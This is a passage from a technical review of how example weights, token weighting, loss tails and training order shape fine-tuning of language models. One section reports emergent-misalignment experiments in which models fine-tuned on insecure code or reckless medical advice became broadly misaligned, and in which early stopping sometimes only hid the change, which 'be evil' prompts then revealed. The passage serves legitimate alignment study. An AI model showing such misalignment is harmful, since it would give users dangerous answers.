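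Weights also keep their effect when the model can't separate the data. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers, and something similar can happen in a language model. Suppose the same prompt appears with two contradictory responses, one at weight 3 and the other at weight 1. If $p$ is the probability of the first response, the loss is $-3\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.75$. The model can't give both responses a probability of 1, so the weights determine the balance between them however long training lasts. The flipped labels in Byrd and Lipton's experiment didn't conflict in this way, because they belonged to different photographs and the network could memorize each one.

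Wang, Chatterji and colleagues instead replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls only as a power of the margin $m$, such as $1/m$. Giving this loss a weight of $w$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $w$, a proportional effect that doesn't fade as the margins grow. In the two-parameter model, this loss leads to the direction (3,−1) when A has a weight of 3, and to about (2.2,−1) when the weights are equal. A prompt with features (2,5) would eventually get a harmful answer when A has a weight of 3 and a harmless one when the weights are equal. With cross-entropy, it would eventually get a harmless answer in both cases.

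The experiments used image networks trained until they fitted all the training data, with ten seeds per setting. One task used cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance, and the other used celebrity photographs. The new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9 points over weighted cross-entropy, and making the weights more extreme than the standard ratio helped further. Stopping early improved results with both losses. Because these were two small image datasets, the result is better evidence for the explanation about loss tails than for replacing the loss in language models.

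In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied weights that change during training, as in methods that keep raising the weight of whichever examples have the highest loss. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) They showed that a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared loss, still reaches the same solution as ordinary training if the weights settle at positive values. Each update is a weighted sum of the examples' gradients, so the parameters can only move within the space those gradients span. Only one point in that space fits all the data, and the weights change only the path to it.

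They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, and showed that it still holds with weak regularization. If the ordinary, unweighted training loss still falls below a small number $\epsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For weighting to have a larger effect, regularization has to be strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse. Otherwise, they argue, better generalization has to come from different data, a better starting model or a different loss.

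### Group-robust training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, had already found this trade-off in practice. They studied group-robust training, which repeatedly raises the weight of groups of examples with high loss to minimize the loss on whichever group the model handles worst.

The experiments used three datasets in which a misleading cue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize hair color, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

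| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group-robust, full length | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When trained to full length, all the models fitted at least 99% of the training examples even in their worst group, so group-robust training had almost no errors left to correct. It helped substantially only on Waterbirds. When training stopped early, the model still made some training errors, and group-robust training shifted them away from the rare groups. Average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with full-length ordinary training on two of the datasets and about 4 points lower on Waterbirds. A strong L2 penalty worked about as well as early stopping on the two image tasks, but it didn't help BERT on MultiNLI.

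Sagawa and colleagues also tested fixed weights, which were less reliable. They gave each group the same total weight and tuned the regularization and stopping time. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because the weights overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the others. Early stopping lets the weights have an effect, but a developer can still choose the wrong weights.

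### How much of this applies to fine-tuning?

These results date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly concern classifiers trained for many epochs. Several of their assumptions fail for a language model trained for only one epoch.

One epoch rarely brings the loss close to zero, since the model sees each example only once and many sentences have more than one reasonable next word. The theory describes the limit of very long training, which training approaches only logarithmically. A typical fine-tuning run has tens to thousands of steps, while in the two-parameter model a threefold weight still visibly affects the parameters' direction after a million steps. The proof by Zhai and colleagues also requires a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model. LoRA doesn't meet this condition, because it trains two small matrices and multiplies them together.

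LoRA doesn't prevent interpolation, though. Its added matrices often contain millions of parameters, and a fine-tuning dataset may have only a few thousand examples, so a model trained for many epochs can still memorize them. The BERT experiment is the closest of these to LoRA fine-tuning, and its example weights still had an effect long after the usual three or four epochs. This suggests that example weights will usually have an effect in a one-epoch run, and that fading is mainly a risk when developers repeat a small dataset many times.

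### Training length and emergent misalignment

Training length also affects off-target shifts when every example has the same weight. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code for one epoch (43 steps), saving checkpoints along the way, and trained the same models on secure code as a control. Two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned on both seeds, and three more did so on one seed, for a total of seven misaligned runs.

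For each of these runs, they found the last checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than the control. It fell between steps 8 and 36. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to about 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

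The insecure-code skill levels off once the model has mostly learned it, while other behaviors are still changing. A shorter run or a smaller learning rate can therefore leave the model with most of the skill and only a small shift in its other behaviors. The first-order formula doesn't capture this difference, because in it a lower learning rate shrinks every change by the same factor.

A checkpoint that passes this test may still have changed, since harmful answers can become more likely before any appear in a sample. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for hidden changes using system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code control and 74% for the fully trained model. Across three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen gave them 43–48% of the time, much closer to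 the fully trained model (52–53%) than to the control (21–27%). Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek but mostly hidden it in Qwen.

Early stopping also failed when the training data were closer to the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. On average, this happened after 39% of the eventual fall in training loss, and no model reached 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. The test includes questions about safety and harm, so it partly measured the behavior that the training was meant to teach.

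Models in other experiments also became substantially misaligned within a single epoch. Paulo and colleagues' models did so after one pass through bad advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned by SFT from teacher models fine-tuned on misaligned data. Its average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch and 33.5% after three, so nearly all of the change happened in the first. Calling these models "overtrained" is therefore misleading, since many had seen each example only once. Even in the insecure-code runs, one DeepSeek model's last safe checkpoint came after eight batches of 128 examples, less than a fifth of the data.

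How well the model has learned the narrow data seems to predict misalignment better than the number of epochs does. Across the learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues compared, training loss correlated with alignment score at 0.84 on 320 questions designed to test for harmful answers and at 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions. These correlations can't prove that learning the data causes the misalignment, but they are consistent with the narrow and broad behaviors sharing part of their gradient.

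Longer training can also undo a safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tries to prevent emergent misalignment by penalizing changes in selected internal features during fine-tuning. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. Internal measurements may not be a reliable warning sign. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the model's internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

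None of these experiments varied the example weights and the length of training together. This matters because upweighting an example also makes the model learn it in fewer steps. If a developer triples the weight of some harmful examples and finds more misalignment after 40 steps, the higher weight may only have sped up a change that would have happened later at the original weight. To check this, the developer could save several checkpoints from each run and compare models that have learned the target behavior equally well.

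## Weighting examples and tokens by how likely the model finds them

In the methods described so far, developers set the weights by hand or from the known size of each group. A trainer can also compute them from the loss, which is higher the less likely the model finds a response. Some researchers give the most weight to high-loss examples, since the model has the most to learn from them. Others give the most weight to low-loss examples, hoping that the model will forget less of what it could already do.

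### Two opposite rules

Hard-example weighting raises an example's weight as its loss rises. One reason is speed, and another is protection against the worst case, which is also the aim of group-robust training. For single examples, the trainer looks for parameters that do well even under the most unfavorable weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \; \sum_i \pi_i\, \ell_i(\theta) - \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$$

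The weights $\pi_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. With the first sum alone, the worst-case weights would all go to the example with the highest loss. The second term, $\tau$ times the entropy of the weights, spreads them out because entropy is largest when the weights are equal. The resulting weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, reversed this rule. Their method, FLOW, takes each example's loss under the pretrained model and chooses the weights that minimize

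$$g(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i\, \ell_i + \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$$

Here the first sum pulls weight toward examples with a low loss, and the second again spreads the weight out. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one example to another can't lower $g$, so the derivative $\ell_i + \tau(\ln \pi_i + 1)$ must be the same for every example. Solving for $\pi_i$ gives weights proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$. FLOW sets $\tau$ to the median loss, so an example with the median loss always gets a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

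The table compares the two rules on three examples with a median loss of 1.

| Loss | FLOW weight | Share of total | Hard-example weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 55% | 1.65 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 33% | 2.72 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 12% | 7.39 | 63% |

FLOW computes its weights once, before training, whereas the robust rule recalculates them from the current loss. Under the robust rule, a hard example therefore loses its extra weight as the model learns it.

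Sanyal and colleagues analyze FLOW with a linear model that has to move from its old parameters to a new solution. An example has a high loss when its features line up with the difference between the old parameters and the new solution, so FLOW gives less weight to the examples that would push the model toward the new solution. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features and $\tau$ at the median, the model moves there at about a fifth of the ordinary speed, even after the weights are rescaled to average 1. The effect of the weights fades with long training, so in this linear model FLOW protects old abilities only if training stops early enough.

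### What FLOW keeps and what it costs

Sanyal and colleagues tested FLOW on ResNet-50, an image network pretrained to recognize the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They fine-tuned it separately on six smaller tasks, such as distinguishing dog breeds or car models. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 91.8% accuracy on the new tasks but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 36.9%. FLOW averaged 86.3% on the new tasks and lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 76.1%. The team measured ImageNet accuracy by putting the network's original output layer back, so part of the large drop may have occurred only because the fine-tuned features no longer matched that layer.

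They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 395,000 math problems with worked answers. The table shows its accuracy in percent. L2 regularization here means penalizing the distance from the pretrained parameters.

| Training | Commonsense | Knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP) | Math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 |
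| L2 regularization | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 |
| FLOW | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 |

FLOW scored 0.8 points lower in math than ordinary fine-tuning but retained 10 more points in programming. L2 regularization did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from staying close to the pretrained model rather than from the easy examples themselves.

FLOW lost more points in math when another team repeated the test. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset and found a loss of 3.6 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, they found a loss of 4.6 points, where Sanyal and colleagues had reported 1.4. FLOW still preserved old abilities, raising the average on the three general tests by about 5 points on both models. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it did about as well as LoRA with equal weights (57.0 against 56.9 on the general tests, and 73.9 against 74.5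 in math).

### Does hard-example weighting cause more forgetting?

Experiments by Liu and colleagues cast doubt on Sanyal and colleagues' expectation that giving hard examples more weight would be "very conducive to forgetting". Liu and colleagues' method, DRIVE, favors easy examples at first and gradually shifts weight to hard ones. To see what each rule contributed, they also trained Llama 3.1 8B with only the easy-example rule or only the hard-example rule.

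| Weighting | General tests | Math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Easy examples only | 58.4 | 73.2 |
| Hard examples only | 52.2 | 79.8 |
| Both (DRIVE) | 57.5 | 77.0 |

As expected, favoring easy examples caused the least forgetting and favoring hard ones taught the most math. But the model trained with hard-example weights also forgot less than the one trained with equal weights. The same happened with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ten everyday image categories, which kept 61.8% accuracy on ImageNet with hard-example weights and 30.0% with equal ones. DRIVE also favors varied examples and penalizes very unequal weights, and either could account for the reduced forgetting, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the loss rule.

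Liang and colleagues gave more weight to hard examples, as measured by the model's current loss throughout training. They fine-tuned two models with LoRA on 100,000 instructions and measured general knowledge with MMLU. Reweighting raised the score from 39.4% to 42.9% on Mistral 7B and from 31.9% to 45.3% on Llama 3.2 3B. But the same Llama model scored 54% before fine-tuning in Sanyal and colleagues' tests and 57% in Liu and colleagues'. If the tests are comparable, the model lost knowledge during fine-tuning with or without reweighting, and reweighting only reduced how much it lost. The result on Qwen3-14B is easier to interpret because the score rose from 68.3% before training to 72.2% with reweighting, compared with 69.5% when training on randomly selected examples.

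A trainer can also choose examples by their similarity to a reference set instead of by loss. TSDS does this by representing each example as a vector and selecting the best matches. Liang and colleagues compared it with loss-based reweighting and found neither consistently better. The two tied on Mistral, but TSDS reached only 34.5% on Llama. On Qwen3-14B, TSDS scored higher on competition math (64.4% against 59.6%) and about the same on MMLU.

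### Weighting tokens by their probability

Most responses mix predictable tokens with surprising ones, and a single weight for the whole response scales the loss on both by the same factor. Token-level methods give each token its own weight $m_t$ and minimize $-\sum_t m_t \ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the training response's token at position $t$.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets $m_t$ to the current value of $p_t$. The trainer treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, explain the reasoning by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own responses and the trainer reinforces each one in proportion to its reward. A model that gives the training response $y^*$ a probability of $p$ would produce it in a fraction $p$ of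 its attempts. To match the SFT update on average, each success would need a reward of $1/p$:

$$\nabla \ln p(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(y = y^*)}{p(y^*)}\,\nabla \ln p(y)\right]$$

SFT therefore acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of 100 for a response at probability 0.01 and 1.1 for one at 0.9. Multiplying each reward by the response's probability $p$ makes both rewards 1. In practice, DFT applies this correction to each token separately.

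The effect is easiest to see in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For the correct token's logit, the gradient has size $1-p$ in ordinary training and $p(1-p)$ in DFT. The table also includes Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, InfoSFT. Only the comparisons within a column matter, because the learning rate can rescale each column.

| Probability of the token | Ordinary SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
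|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.071 |

Ordinary training pushes about ten times as hard on a token the model gives a probability of 0.01 as on one it gives 0.9, whereas DFT pushes nine times as hard on the more likely token.

Giving unlikely tokens extra weight instead can sharply reduce accuracy. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 math problems with several weighting rules. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 65.1% on a standard math test. It scored 35.6% after training with OverTone, a rule that favors unlikely tokens, compared with 54.8% with ordinary SFT and 70.9% with DFT.

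Yu and colleagues explain that a low probability can mean different things. If the model is confident that an answer is 6 and the training response has 5, the low probability points to a mistake worth correcting. If the response has "essentially" where the model would have written "basically", there is little to learn. Their method, RankTuner, compares the training token's rank among the model's predictions with the average rank of tokens sampled from the model. This gives more weight to confident mistakes than to harmless differences in wording. When they inserted noise into the data, the 10% of tokens that RankTuner weighted most heavily contained 26% of the noise, compared with 40% for a rule based on probability alone.

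### InfoSFT, PriFT and Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues derive InfoSFT by asking how far training should move the model toward a response. If the trainer also penalizes distance from the original model, a reward adds a fixed amount to the response's log-odds, or $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best amount brings the response to the probability that an expert would give it and no further, since the training response is usually just one of several good ones. The expert's probability is unknown, so InfoSFT uses 0.93 for every token, which is about the average probability that models give to the tokens of their own correct answers. Its weight is

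$$m_t = p_t\,\big[\text{logit}(0.93) - \text{logit}(p_t)\big]_+$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, because a negative weight would make common words like "of" less likely. The weight is highest for tokens with a probability of about 0.57.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, address a different problem. Because DFT computes its weights from the model in training, a token that becomes more likely also gets more weight. They divided the tokens of 64 held-out responses into five groups by their initial probability and followed them during DFT training. The median probability rose to almost 1 in the groups that started highest and fell toward 0 in those that started lowest. PriFT breaks this loop by taking the probability from a frozen copy of the original model:

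$$m_t = p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A fixed reference isn't enough by itself. When the reference model had already trained on 2,000 examples, much of the benefit disappeared.

A second version, PriFT-mass, either trains on a token at full weight or drops it. It adds up the original probabilities of the training token and every token that is equally or less likely, and keeps the training token if the sum is at least 0.5. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, their sums are 1, 0.60 and 0.25, so PriFT-mass would keep either of the first two and drop the third. This retains tokens where several continuations are reasonable and none has a high probability.

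Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), from Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, also uses a frozen copy but shows it the correct final answer $c$. By Bayes' rule, the weight is PriFT's weight multiplied by how much the token raises the chance of that answer:

$$m_t = p_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\frac{p_0(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p_0(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

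A step that doubles the chance of reaching the correct answer gets double the weight. The prompt for the model being trained never includes the answer. For programming tasks, the frozen copy of the model gets a short description of the algorithm, which worked better than the full solution (59.7% against 57.7% on average).

All three teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the same collection, but they used different amounts of data and different tests. The scores in the table are therefore comparable only within a row.

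| Method and measure | Before | SFT | DFT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSFT, one answer | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| InfoSFT, any of 8 correct | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| PriFT-mass, average answer | 21.0 | 23.5 | 35.9 | 40.7 |
| PriFT-mass, any of 16 correct | 64.1 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 69.6 |
| SPFT, average answer | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 42.7 |
| SPFT, any of 8 correct | 61.1 | 57.5 | 49.8 | 64.7 |

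Hu and colleagues also compared SPFT with PriFT. SPFT did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (42.7 against 38.7) but slightly worse on Qwen3-8B (47.8 against 48.6), so knowing the answer doesn't always improve the weights. A variant that drops tokens with below-average weight did better than both on Qwen3-8B, at 49.7.

### Sharpening existing habits

DFT raises the average score in all three comparisons, but it lowers the chance that at least one of several answers is correct. The model repeats its most likely solution more often and produces fewer alternatives.

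This happens because DFT raises the probability of the training tokens rather than their log-probability, since $p\,\nabla \ln p = \nabla p$. Suppose that in some context 60% of the training responses continue with token A and 40% with token B. Ordinary training is optimal when the model matches those shares. DFT instead favors the highest average probability of the training token, which is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ for a model that matches the shares and 0.6 for one that always writes A. Hu and colleagues prove in general that, with enough training, DFT puts all the probability on the most common token in the data. In a shorter run, the model's starting preference also matters, because the probability of a token that starts out very unlikely hardly changes.

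PriFT and SPFT have a different optimum, which is proportional to the data's frequencies times the frozen model's probabilities. This prevents DFT's collapse onto one answer, but it also means the original model's preference can outweigh data that contradict it. If the original model gave A 20% and B 80%, PriFT would settle at 27% for A and 73% for B, so the model would still prefer B although most of the training examples have A.

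The same arithmetic could apply to a disposition. If 60% of the training responses to some kind of question begin with an apology, DFT would push the model toward apologizing every time. With PriFT, a model that rarely apologized before fine-tuning would mostly keep behaving that way.

Sharpening can also limit the gains from later training. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to several fine-tuned models. On Qwen3-8B, the DFT model started well ahead of the SFT model but gained only 3.3 points, finishing at 39.6. The SFT model gained 19.5 points and finished at 42.7, while PriFT-mass finished at 47.7. On a smaller model, though, DFT stayed ahead of SFT.

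### Does favoring likely data preserve old abilities?

The usual argument is that training on unlikely data changes the model a lot, and large changes cause forgetting. FLOW's results support this for whole examples. For tokens, whether the argument holds depends on which model the probabilities come from.

DFT favors likely tokens, yet it moved the model's predictions farther from the original model's than ordinary SFT did, both in Wang, Salzmann and colleagues' medical experiments and in Hu and colleagues' math experiments. DFT can also make a model forget more than SFT does. When Wang, Salzmann and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 35,000 programming examples, its score on an established programming test fell from 82.9% to 68.3% with SFT, 60.4% with DFT and 78.7% with PriFT-mass. Results outside the training subject are mixed. After math training in Yu and colleagues' experiments, DFT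 scored far below SFT on school science questions (26.5% against 42.3%) but slightly above it on graduate-level ones (27.9% against 25.0%).

PriFT's success doesn't fully confirm the argument either. In the medical experiments, it changed the original model's predictions about as much as ordinary SFT did, so smaller overall change can't fully explain its better scores. The gains remained when Wang, Salzmann and colleagues normalized the weights to test whether weights below 1 were just acting like a lower learning rate.

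To compare learning and forgetting fairly, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models with each method using many combinations of learning rate and number of epochs, then compared the whole range of outcomes. Otherwise, a method could appear to forget less only because it learned less. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions and to use software tools, and measured old abilities as average accuracy in programming, math and following instructions. InfoSFT gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on both tasks. On tool use, ordinary SFT learned the task more aggressively but lost more of the model's old abilities.

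*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes lowering the learning rate on batches with a high loss instead of reweighting tokens. This makes the updates on those batches smaller, but hard tokens keep their full share within each batch.

### When the unlikely tokens are the lesson

Giving surprising tokens little weight is a serious problem when the model needs to learn them. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 70,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen gave the marker that opens this reasoning a very low probability, so DFT and InfoSFT gave it little weight and the model never learned the format. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 43.7% before training. After two epochs, it was 52.4% with ordinary SFT, 47.5% with InfoSFT and 38.1% with DFT. One epoch of SFT followed by one of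 InfoSFT reached 50.9%, and gave the best result on a harder competition. This suggests using ordinary SFT first to make the new format likely, then a token rule to refine it.

The starting model matters in the same way. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 3.2% of the problems in Sabbaghi and colleagues' math test. SFT raised this to 24.0% and DFT only to 15.5%, although DFT had done better than SFT on the Qwen model that was already much better at math.

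Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found even stronger evidence against discarding unlikely tokens. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. Training on only the half of the tokens with higher probability under the original model lowered accuracy from 31.4% to 30.6%. Training on only the less likely half raised it to 35.7%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary SFT on all the tokens and 35.8% for weighting every token by its probability under the original model. In a subject where the model performs poorly, much of the useful information seems to be in the tokens to which it assigns low probability.

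### Values and safety

The main experiments on these methods measure accuracy in subjects like math, programming and general knowledge. The instruction-following test in Sabbaghi and colleagues' measure of old abilities comes closest to measuring a disposition. A model could keep its scores on all of these tests while becoming more likely to flatter users or comply with harmful requests.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) does measure safety. It sets a separate requirement for each training example, so training in effect finds a different penalty weight for each one. On Llama-2-7B, a single fixed weight for all prompts penalized refusals of safe requests far too heavily and refusals of unsafe ones too lightly. With separate requirements, the refusal rate was 99.8%, and 96.6% of answers were harmless. The trained model won 45% of comparisons with the original model on general instructions, so the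 added safety made it somewhat less useful.

Safety methods often focus on a few decisive tokens. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to copy a teacher's refusals, and gives the most weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. This weighting is roughly the reverse of DFT's. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects refusals during later fine-tuning by penalizing changes in the probabilities of a small set of safety-related tokens, with a larger penalty for the more important ones.

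The formulas suggest that DFT could be a poor choice for teaching refusals. If a model starts a refusal with a probability of 0.01, DFT gives the first word of a training refusal only 1% of the weight it would have in ordinary fine-tuning. The model might then learn to continue a refusal well without learning to start one.

The same property could help when the unlikely behavior is harmful. If an aligned model finds an openly harmful response unlikely, FLOW and PriFT will reduce its weight without anyone labeling it. Insecure code could escape this downweighting because most of its tokens are ordinary code that the model predicts easily, and FLOW might even upweight it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that a nonnegative weight can scale a token's gradient but can't reverse it, so downweighting a bad example can keep the model from learning a new behavior but doesn't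 by itself remove one it already has.

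## Training order as a weight that changes over time

A curriculum is a planned order of training examples. It amounts to giving each example a weight $w_i(t)$ that depends on the training step $t$. With one pass over shuffled data, $w_i(t)$ is 1 at the single step that uses example $i$ and 0 at every other step. Methods that recompute weights from the current loss are curricula in this sense too. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters at step $t$ by

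$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta_t \sum_i w_i(t)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Trainers usually change the learning rate $\eta_t$ during a run, which in effect rescales the weights of all the examples in a step.

### How quickly an early example fades

Take a model with one parameter $\theta$, and let example $i$ have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - a_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the answer it teaches. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 1, a step on this example gives

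$$\theta_{new} = \theta - 0.1\,(\theta - a_i) = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,a_i$$

Each step multiplies the effect of every earlier example by 0.9, so an example keeps 12% of its original effect after 20 later steps and 0.5% after 50.

Order therefore matters even when the model sees every example once at weight 1. Suppose 50 examples teach the answer 0, another 50 teach the answer 1, and $\theta$ starts at 0. Then $\theta$ ends at 0.995 if the examples that teach 1 come last, at 0.005 if they come first, and near 0.5 if the two kinds alternate. An example placed 20 steps before the end would need a weight of 8.2 to affect the final $\theta$ as much as the last example does.

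A decaying learning rate works against this, because it makes the late steps small. In general, the share of example $i$ in the final parameter is

$$c_i = \eta_i \prod_{j>i} (1-\eta_j)$$

The table shows the sum of these shares for each block of ten steps in a 100-step run. The decaying rate falls linearly from 0.1 to 0.001.

| Steps | Constant rate | Decaying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | under 0.01% | 0.9% |
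| 41–50 | 0.3% | 11.9% |
| 61–70 | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| 81–90 | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| 91–100 | 65.1% | 5.4% |

At a constant learning rate, the last ten examples determine most of the result. With decay, they have about half the weight they would have if all examples counted equally, and examples roughly two thirds of the way through count most. Shuffling spreads these differences evenly across the kinds of example, but each example's effective weight still depends on its position. This is one reason to repeat a run with several data orders, as Paulo and colleagues did.

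Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use a formula of the same form for AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. If $\lambda$ is the strength of this weight decay, the update at step $i$ contributes

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

to the final parameters. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, as it often is in fine-tuning, the product stays near 1 and the contributions simply follow the learning rate. An early example then fades only if later examples push the same parameters the other way.

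To check the formula, Bergsma and colleagues measured the loss of finished models on each of their training batches, in the original order. The formula alone overestimated the influence of early batches. After they added a factor that grows with training progress, the predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98.

### Placing the best data last

Bengio and colleagues brought curriculum learning to wide attention in machine learning in 2009. The classic version moves from easy examples to hard ones, so it needs a measure of difficulty and a rule for when to move on. Results since then have been mixed. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) describes numerous failures, citing *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021), and notes that curricula have not become an established part of training leading language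 models. It also cites *Beyond Random Sampling* as evidence that ordering can make pretraining more efficient. In that study, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 language models using six measures of difficulty.

Developers of language models often save their best data for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is lowest. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that sorting data from worst to best clearly beat shuffling when the learning rate was constant, but the advantage shrank under the usual decay. With a gentler decay and the last few checkpoints averaged, sorting raised benchmark scores by 1.64% over shuffling.

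Bergsma and colleagues tested placement more directly by training ten copies of a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy data in a different tenth of the run. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code was just before the drop. The ordinary training loss kept falling after the drop, which could easily mislead a developer into putting the code after it. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that when the learning rate decays to zero, models have the lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end of training, as in the table above.

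The same reasoning may explain why finishing Llama 3's training with math problems helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model trained on this data for only about three steps, when the learning rate was already close to zero.

More than 250 training runs in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) show that the learning rate schedule can reverse which data order is best. The runs continued pretraining on a fixed amount of math text and a larger amount of web text. When the learning rate decayed throughout, mixing in the math earlier gave a lower final loss on math than saving it for the end. At a constant rate, saving it for the end was better. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the math was added and lowering it only during the last 10–40% of the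 remaining steps. In a smaller test in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated data in the final tenth of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly hurt when the rate fell smoothly.

These experiments measured loss and benchmark scores in pretraining, so they are weak evidence about dispositions. But the arithmetic also applies to fine-tuning with a decaying learning rate, where a block of safety examples at the end could have much less effect than its size suggests. The pretraining schedule can also affect fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after SFT if the learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining.

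### When misaligned data come early

Bruijns and colleagues tested whether the timing of bad data in pretraining affects what later fine-tuning can undo. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial language of short personal profiles. Five rules linked the facts in a profile, such as a rule that anyone named Alice had to be a builder. A sentence counted as misaligned if it broke a rule, a much narrower meaning than usual.

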